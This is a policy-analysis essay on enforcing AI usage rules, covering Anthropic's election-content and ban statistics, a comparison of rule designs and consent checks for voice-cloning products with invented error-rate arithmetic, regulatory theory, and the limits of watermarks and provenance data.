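Violations are so rare that it is hard to enforce the rules without bothering innocent people. At those rates, a million conversations would include about 5,100 on elections, of which about 20 would break the rules. If a classifier hypothetically flagged 1% of the harmless ones by mistake, it would flag about 51, more than twice the number of real violations.

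The 0.002% figure is also a poor measure of organised deception. The Malaysian operator built its dashboards with Claude Code, a programming tool, and the Bangladeshi operator connected his own software directly to the model, so a sample from the consumer app may miss this kind of work entirely. Anyone who counts violations by reading conversations will miss those that look innocent in the text, such as an accurate article written for a fake newspaper.

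### 1.45 million banned accounts

Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. It received about 52,000 appeals in the same period, or about one for every 28 bans. Roughly 3% of appeals succeeded, overturning about 1,700 bans.

Readers can learn almost nothing about political content from these numbers. The total covers breaches of the usage policy, the terms of service and the rules on which countries can use Claude, and Anthropic doesn't break it down by clause. An account that a spammer opened with a stolen card may count the same as one that a campaign used for fake endorsements. The period also includes about eleven weeks under the old ban on advocacy and fifteen under the narrower rules, so readers can't tell from the total whether account bans for political content fell after the change.

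The small number of successful appeals doesn't mean that Anthropic makes few mistakes. Someone running 29 accounts has little reason to appeal the loss of one, and an honest user may just switch to another company's chatbot. A rejected appeal could mean that the ban was right or that the second reviewer made the same error as the first. The ban figures also leave out people whose requests Claude refused, although these rules are most likely to harm an ordinary candidate when Claude wrongly refuses to write a speech.

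To estimate the error rate of one clause, such as the ban on misleading political information, Anthropic would have to let someone check two samples. The checker would find false alarms by looking at cases where Anthropic had applied the clause and counting the claims that weren't misleading. Finding misses would require a sample of the political content Anthropic had allowed, and for much of it the checker would need to know where the text ended up.

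## One rule on voice cloning written three ways

Voice cloning software copies a person's voice from a recording and can then use it to read out words the person never said. A podcaster can use it to fix a line she misspoke, and someone with a disease that will take his speech can save his voice for later. *Instant vs. Professional Voice Cloning* (Limebear) lists both among the uses of ElevenLabs, an AI audio company. Scammers use voice cloning to pose as relatives in trouble. In *Statement of Justin Brookman*, Brookman (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee about a grandparent who went to the bank for $5,000 after a "grandson" phoned about a car accident. The teller said it was a scam, but the grandparent was sure the voice was the grandson's and didn't believe her.

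Suppose a company that sells this software wants to deal with the problem in one sentence of its usage policy. It could write any of these:

- You may not use our tools to copy a real person's voice.
- You may not use our tools to deceive or defraud anyone.
- You may copy a real person's voice only after we have verified that person's permission.

The first sentence is a process rule and the second is an effect rule. The consent rule is a process rule with an exception, because it applies to every clone, whatever it is used to say, until the company has verified permission.

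| Request | No cloning | No deceiving or defrauding | Only with verified permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| A podcaster fixes a line in her own voice | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| A scammer copies a grandson's voice to ask for bail money | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A comedian copies a president's voice for an obvious parody | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden unless the president agrees |
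| An actor licenses his voice to a seller of quack cures | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A scammer uses a ready-made AI voice to pose as a tax official | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |

The effect rule gives the answer most people would want in all five cases, because it specifies the harm. The other two rules have a loophole for the fake tax official, who doesn't need to sound like anyone in particular. This is a common kind of scam. In letters published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan describes callers who use AI-generated voices to pose as staff of government agencies, banks and utilities.

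The consent rule also requires a comedian to get the president's permission before parodying him with a cloned voice, and Congress is debating the same problem. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) describes a bill that would make platforms remove deepfakes unless the person portrayed has licensed them. According to the software agency Fora Soft, Senator Ted Cruz blocked a quick vote on the bill in September because he wanted stronger protection for satire and commentary.

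### Ten thousand invented requests

The effect rule looks best on paper, but a company can't know for certain what its customers intend, so it has to enforce the rule with an imperfect test. All the numbers in this example are invented. The company gets 10,000 requests to clone a voice. In 200 of them the customer means to deceive someone, and the other 9,800 are honest.

The ban stops all 200 deceptive requests and blocks all 9,800 honest ones.

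To enforce the effect rule, the company runs a classifier that catches 80% of deceptive requests (its sensitivity) and lets through 95% of honest ones (its specificity). It blocks 160 deceptive requests and 490 honest ones.

The company enforces the consent rule with a check that 90% of deceivers and 10% of honest users fail. The check stops 180 deceivers but also blocks 980 honest users, including comedians and people with bad microphones.

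The company could also require customers to pass both checks. If the checks are independent, a deceiver passes both with probability 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, so 4 deceivers get through and the company stops 196. An honest user passes both with probability 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%, so the company blocks 1,421 honest users.

Which is best depends on how bad each mistake is. Let blocking one honest request cost 1 unit and missing one deceptive request cost *k* units:

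total cost = honest requests blocked + *k* × deceptive requests missed

| | Honest blocked | Deceptive missed | Cost if *k* = 1 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 26 | *k* = 100 | *k* = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 200 | 200 | 2,000 | 5,200 | 20,000 | 600,000 |
| Classifier | 490 | 40 | 530 | 890 | 1,530 | 4,490 | 120,490 |
| Consent check | 980 | 20 | 1,000 | 1,180 | 1,500 | 2,980 | 60,980 |
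| Both checks | 1,421 | 4 | 1,425 | 1,461 | 1,525 | 1,821 | 13,421 |
| Ban | 9,800 | 0 | 9,800 | 9,800 | 9,800 | 9,800 | 9,800 |

Doing nothing is best when *k* is below about 3. The classifier is best from there to 24.5, the consent check alone is best up to about 27.6, and both checks together are best up to about 2,095. The ban makes sense only above that. A company that chose the ban would have to think that missing one scammer is worse than turning away two thousand honest customers.

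*k* is hard to estimate. Suppose a blocked podcaster loses $20 worth of time and a successful scam costs a grandparent $5,000. If every missed request led to one successful scam, *k* would be 250, and the company should use both checks. If only one in ten did, *k* would be 25, and three of the options would cost almost the same. But one clone can fool many people, and a man who is about to lose his speech loses far more than $20 if the company turns him away.

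The result for both checks also depends heavily on the checks failing independently, which is doubtful because a careful scammer may be good at getting past both. In the worst case, the 20 deceivers who pass the consent check are all among the 40 whom the classifier misses. Adding the classifier would then stop no more deceivers but would still block another 441 honest requests.

Retries matter just as much. ElevenLabs allows more than one attempt at verifying its higher-quality clones, and any company with honest customers probably has to do the same. If everyone in the example gets two independent tries at the consent check, only 98 honest users fail both, but 38 deceivers get through instead of 20. With these results, the check rejects fewer honest users and lets through fewer deceivers than the classifier does. But real attempts aren't independent, since someone with a speech impairment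 may fail every time.

### What voice companies check now

Consumer Reports, the American consumer group where Brookman works, tested six voice-cloning products in a March 2025 study. Its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from publicly available audio and succeeded easily with ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. These four companies had no technical way to confirm consent and relied on a ticked box or a similar declaration. Descript and Resemble AI made misuse harder by requiring the customer to speak a specific phrase. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* called for a technical consent check at every company.

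Having users tick a box to confirm consent puts a consent rule in the policy but doesn't enforce it. The box might deter a careless fan, but it won't stop a scammer who is prepared to steal $5,000.

Some companies have since changed their practices. On 23 September 2026 Speechify stopped accepting a typed name and email as proof of consent from developers who use its API. According to Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*, the speaker must now read out a phrase that Speechify issues. Speechify checks that the words match the phrase and that the speaker's voice matches the one to be cloned, and it keeps the recording. It gave developers less than its usual 12 months' notice because it considered unverified cloning a safety liability. Voices that customers had already cloned stayed available, including any made without permission.

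A spoken check isn't enough, though. Two months earlier, the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), prepared by law students at UCLA, had reported on tests of Speechify's own apps. The apps already had users read a script, but the testers found that this step didn't establish anyone's permission. They also got cloned and ready-made voices to read out well-known scam scripts, and had a clone of Joe Biden repeat the message of the 2024 New Hampshire robocall. The complaint is an argument for legal action, so it presents Speechify in the worst light. Still, a company could have shown a regulator that script-reading step as proof that it had a consent check.

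ElevenLabs describes its checks inconsistently. ElevenLabs' *Voice cloning* says that both "instant" and "professional" clones include voice verification. But Limebear, writing on the company's site, says that instant clones need only a confirmation of consent, and ElevenLabs' *Instant Voice Cloning* tells users to confirm that they have the right to clone the voice. If those two pages are right, the company has put its weaker check on its faster product, which needs about a minute of audio, while a professional clone needs at least half an hour. The lower quality of an instant clone isn't much protection, because a frightened grandparent on the phone probably won't notice it.

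OpenAI limits custom voices to eligible customers, who must provide a sample of the voice to copy and a recording of the voice actor reading a consent phrase. Customers can also create a voice from a written description. OpenAI requires no consent recording for these voices because there is no speaker's recording to copy, and relies instead on a ban on impersonating others. It therefore applies a consent rule to copied voices and something closer to an effect rule to invented ones, and the second rule applies to the fake tax official.

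Even a good check has limits. ElevenLabs admits that verification can't guarantee that a recording belongs to the person making the request, only that this person was present and taking part. Verification also doesn't show what the speaker agreed to. An actor may agree to a clone for an audiobook and then find it used to advertise a diet pill. Microsoft requires the company's name as well as the speaker's when a customer submits a consent recording, which at least ties the permission to a named company. BeyondWords, a text-to-speech company, lets customers upload contracts alongside the speaker's statement. A company could go further and have the speaker read out the clone's purpose.

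Honest people fail these checks too. BeyondWords warns that verification may fail if the recording is unclear or doesn't closely match the samples. A woman who has lost her speech, and has only old home videos to clone her voice from, can't read out a phrase. She has a strong reason to want a clone, so a company with a strict consent check needs another way for her to prove who she is, such as a video call with staff.

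### When theory favours fixing the process

The law professor Louis Kaplow compared the costs of rules and standards in a 1992 article, *Rules versus Standards*. In his terms, a lawmaker who writes a rule, such as "do not exceed 55 miles per hour", decides what the law requires before people act. With a standard, such as "do not drive at an unreasonable speed", a judge decides afterwards. Rules cost more to write, because somebody has to study the problem in advance. Standards cost more to follow and enforce, because people have to guess what the law requires or pay for advice, and somebody has to decide each case.

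So the choice depends partly on how often similar cases come up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a detailed rule on cloning costs $50,000 to design and 10 cents per request to apply, while a bare ban on deception costs $5,000 to write and $2 per request for a reviewer's time. The detailed rule becomes cheaper after $45,000 ÷ $1.90, or about 23,700 requests. A large voice company would reach that number quickly, but a studio that clones four actors a year never would, so it could sensibly judge each job individually.

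Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards is separate from the one between process and effect. "No cloned voice may ask for payment in gift cards" is a rule about what the content does, and the company can settle its meaning in advance. "Take reasonable care when copying a voice" is a standard about process. Kaplow also pointed out that a rule can be as detailed as its writer likes. The ban on cloning blocks the podcaster because it is crude, and the company could exempt people who copy their own voices without giving up the certainty of a rule. His argument favours specifying the process in advance when requests are frequent and similar, and when the company already knows which ones it wants to stop.

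Schauer's theory is about how well what a rule names stands in for what its author worries about. In his and Zeckhauser's example, 99% of shops' sales of magazines without covers were frauds. In the voice example, only 2% of cloning requests are deceptive, so "cloning" is a very poor stand-in for "deception". "Cloning by someone who failed the consent check" is better, but most of the people it covers are still innocent, since only 180 of those 1,160 people, or about 16%, are deceivers.

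But Schauer didn't think a rule's mistakes were enough to justify dropping it, because people who judge every case on its merits also make mistakes. The classifier is an attempt to judge the merits, and it misses twice as many deceivers as the consent check does. His argument favours a rule about the process when the process usually accompanies the harm, or when whoever would judge the harm directly is likely to get it wrong. A moderator who has ten seconds and doesn't know whom the customer plans to call is quite likely to misjudge the harm.

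*Management-Based Regulation*, a 2003 article by Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer, uses the term "technology-based regulation" for means rules and "performance-based regulation" for ends rules. It adds a third type, "management-based regulation", in which a regulator requires firms to plan for and manage their own risks. For example, food safety law often requires a factory to identify where contamination could happen, set up controls at those points and keep records.

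| Approach | Works best when | A version for voice cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Technology-based | Firms are alike and the regulator knows what works | Every company must use a spoken consent phrase and a watermark |
| Performance-based | Someone can measure the results | Fewer than a set number of frauds per million clips |
| Management-based | Firms differ and results are hard to measure | Each company must study how people could misuse its product, test its safeguards and keep records |

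Voice cloning fits the last row fairly well. Podcast-editing software, an API for call centres and a tool for people losing their speech have different customers and risks. Nobody can count the frauds per million clips, because victims rarely know which software made the voice. Under management-based rules, a company can write an impressive plan but then ignore it, so a regulator needs the power to inspect and test.

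A regulator can't measure how many people a company's customers deceive, but it can get some of the benefit of a performance standard by measuring how well the consent check works. It could hire a few hundred volunteers and have some try to clone their own voices while others try to clone the voice of a volunteer who has refused. A rule could then cap how often the check blocks the first group and how often it lets the second group through, and leave the company to choose its method. Such a rule would have caught the script-reading step at Speechify, which a rule requiring "a spoken consent check" might not have. It would also protect honest users, since a company couldn't pass by rejecting everyone.

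Under Coglianese and Lazer's scheme, prescribing the process suits cases where outcomes are hard to observe and one method works across the industry. Requiring some kind of working consent check probably meets those conditions, but requiring a particular phrase or piece of software probably doesn't, because the method will have to change as fakes improve.

### Who can see what

All three theories depend on what the person enforcing a rule can find out. A voice company and a social media platform each see only part of what happens. The voice company sees the sample, the account, the text the customer types and the audio that comes out. The platform sees the post, its caption, how far it spreads and what users report.

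| | Voice company | Platform |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI made the voice | Yes, for its own tools | Only from marks, detection or the user's own disclosure |
| Whether the speaker agreed | Partly, if it checks | Rarely, unless the speaker complains |
| What the voice says | Yes, if it keeps or scans the output | Yes |
| Who hears it, and with what caption | No | Yes |
| Whether anyone loses money | No | Rarely |

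Hassan's letter to ElevenLabs is a decent list of what a voice company could look for. She asked whether it flags phrases that are common in scams, stops users from posing as bank or government officials, and asks customers why they want a clone. She also asked about its list of "no-go voices", public figures whom users may not clone, and what percentage of attempts it stops in real time. Without that figure, outsiders can't replace the invented error rates above with real ones. According to the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026), LOVO, Speechify and VEED also received requests for information.

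The text of a voice recording can reveal more about fraud than the text of an email. Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing email looks like any other, but a script in which a grandchild begs for bail money and asks his grandmother not to tell anyone is suspicious when the voice has just been cloned. Consumer Reports recommends that companies block audio with phrases like these. Novelists and people who train bank staff to spot fraud will sometimes want the same words, so companies need an appeals process or a human reviewer. Some software now converts a caller's speech into another voice as he talks. Because there is no script to scan in advance, the company would have to monitor the conversation itself.

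ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy*, updated in October 2026, says the company reviews possible violations in context, including the content's purpose. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* prohibits using generated content for frauds and scams, and Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for signs of this. Both companies are right to consider purpose, but they will often learn it only when a victim or a platform tells them. ElevenLabs has a form for people who believe someone has used their voice without consent. It is useful to an actor who hears himself in an advertisement, but less useful to a grandson whose voice was cloned for a scam, because he may not find out until the money is gone.

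For phone scams, even the platform's column in the table is mostly empty. The New Hampshire robocall reached thousands of voters by telephone, so social networks had no post to review. A phone company can see that one customer is placing thousands of short calls but doesn't normally listen to them. A bank sees a worried customer withdrawing $5,000, so the teller in Brookman's account was the only person in a position to stop the scam.

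### What provenance data adds and where it gets lost

Provenance data, which records where a file came from and what people did to it, can give the platform some of the information the voice company has. For a recording, the main forms are signed metadata and a watermark in the sound itself, the two hidden marks that the EU's code of practice asks for. The metadata's signature lets anyone check who signed it and whether the audio has been altered since.

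The signed record is more informative than the watermark but easier to lose. Converting the file to another format or uploading it to a platform may remove the record. If somebody plays the clip through a loudspeaker and records it again, the new file won't have the signed record. A watermark is more likely to survive, though compression and background noise can degrade it. A phone call carries no file, so the signed record never reaches the listener, and the narrow frequency range of many phone lines can also degrade watermarks. OpenAI tells customers to preserve these marks, but dishonest customers may ignore that instruction.

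A missing watermark therefore proves very little. The recording may be genuine, the watermark may have degraded, or the scammer may have used software that never added one. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) offers example code for a "voice consent gate" that developers can build into their tools, but someone who runs an open voice model on their own computer can leave out both the gate and the watermark.

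A mark that survives shows that a certain company's software made the voice, but not whether the speaker agreed or whether the words are true, so on its own it supports a process rule. The company could add a note that the speaker had passed a consent check, and a platform could then treat verified clones differently from unverified ones. But the actor's advertisement for quack cures would carry the same note.

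Provenance data is probably most useful for tracing a clip after someone complains. The watermark identifies the company, the company's logs identify the account, and payment details may identify the person. Consumer Reports recommended that companies watermark their audio, have a tool to recognise it, and collect customers' credit card details. In its tests, four of the six companies required only a name, an email address or both, so tracing a clip could have led only to an invented name.

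Investigators can sometimes trace a voice clone without a watermark. Brookman cites an analysis by the audio-security company Pindrop that identified the speech software behind the Biden robocall, and two people turned out to have made the clone with ElevenLabs, but by then voters had already received the call. Provenance data would help the grandparent with the "grandson" on the line only if her phone or phone network checked for a watermark during the call and warned her before she left for the bank.
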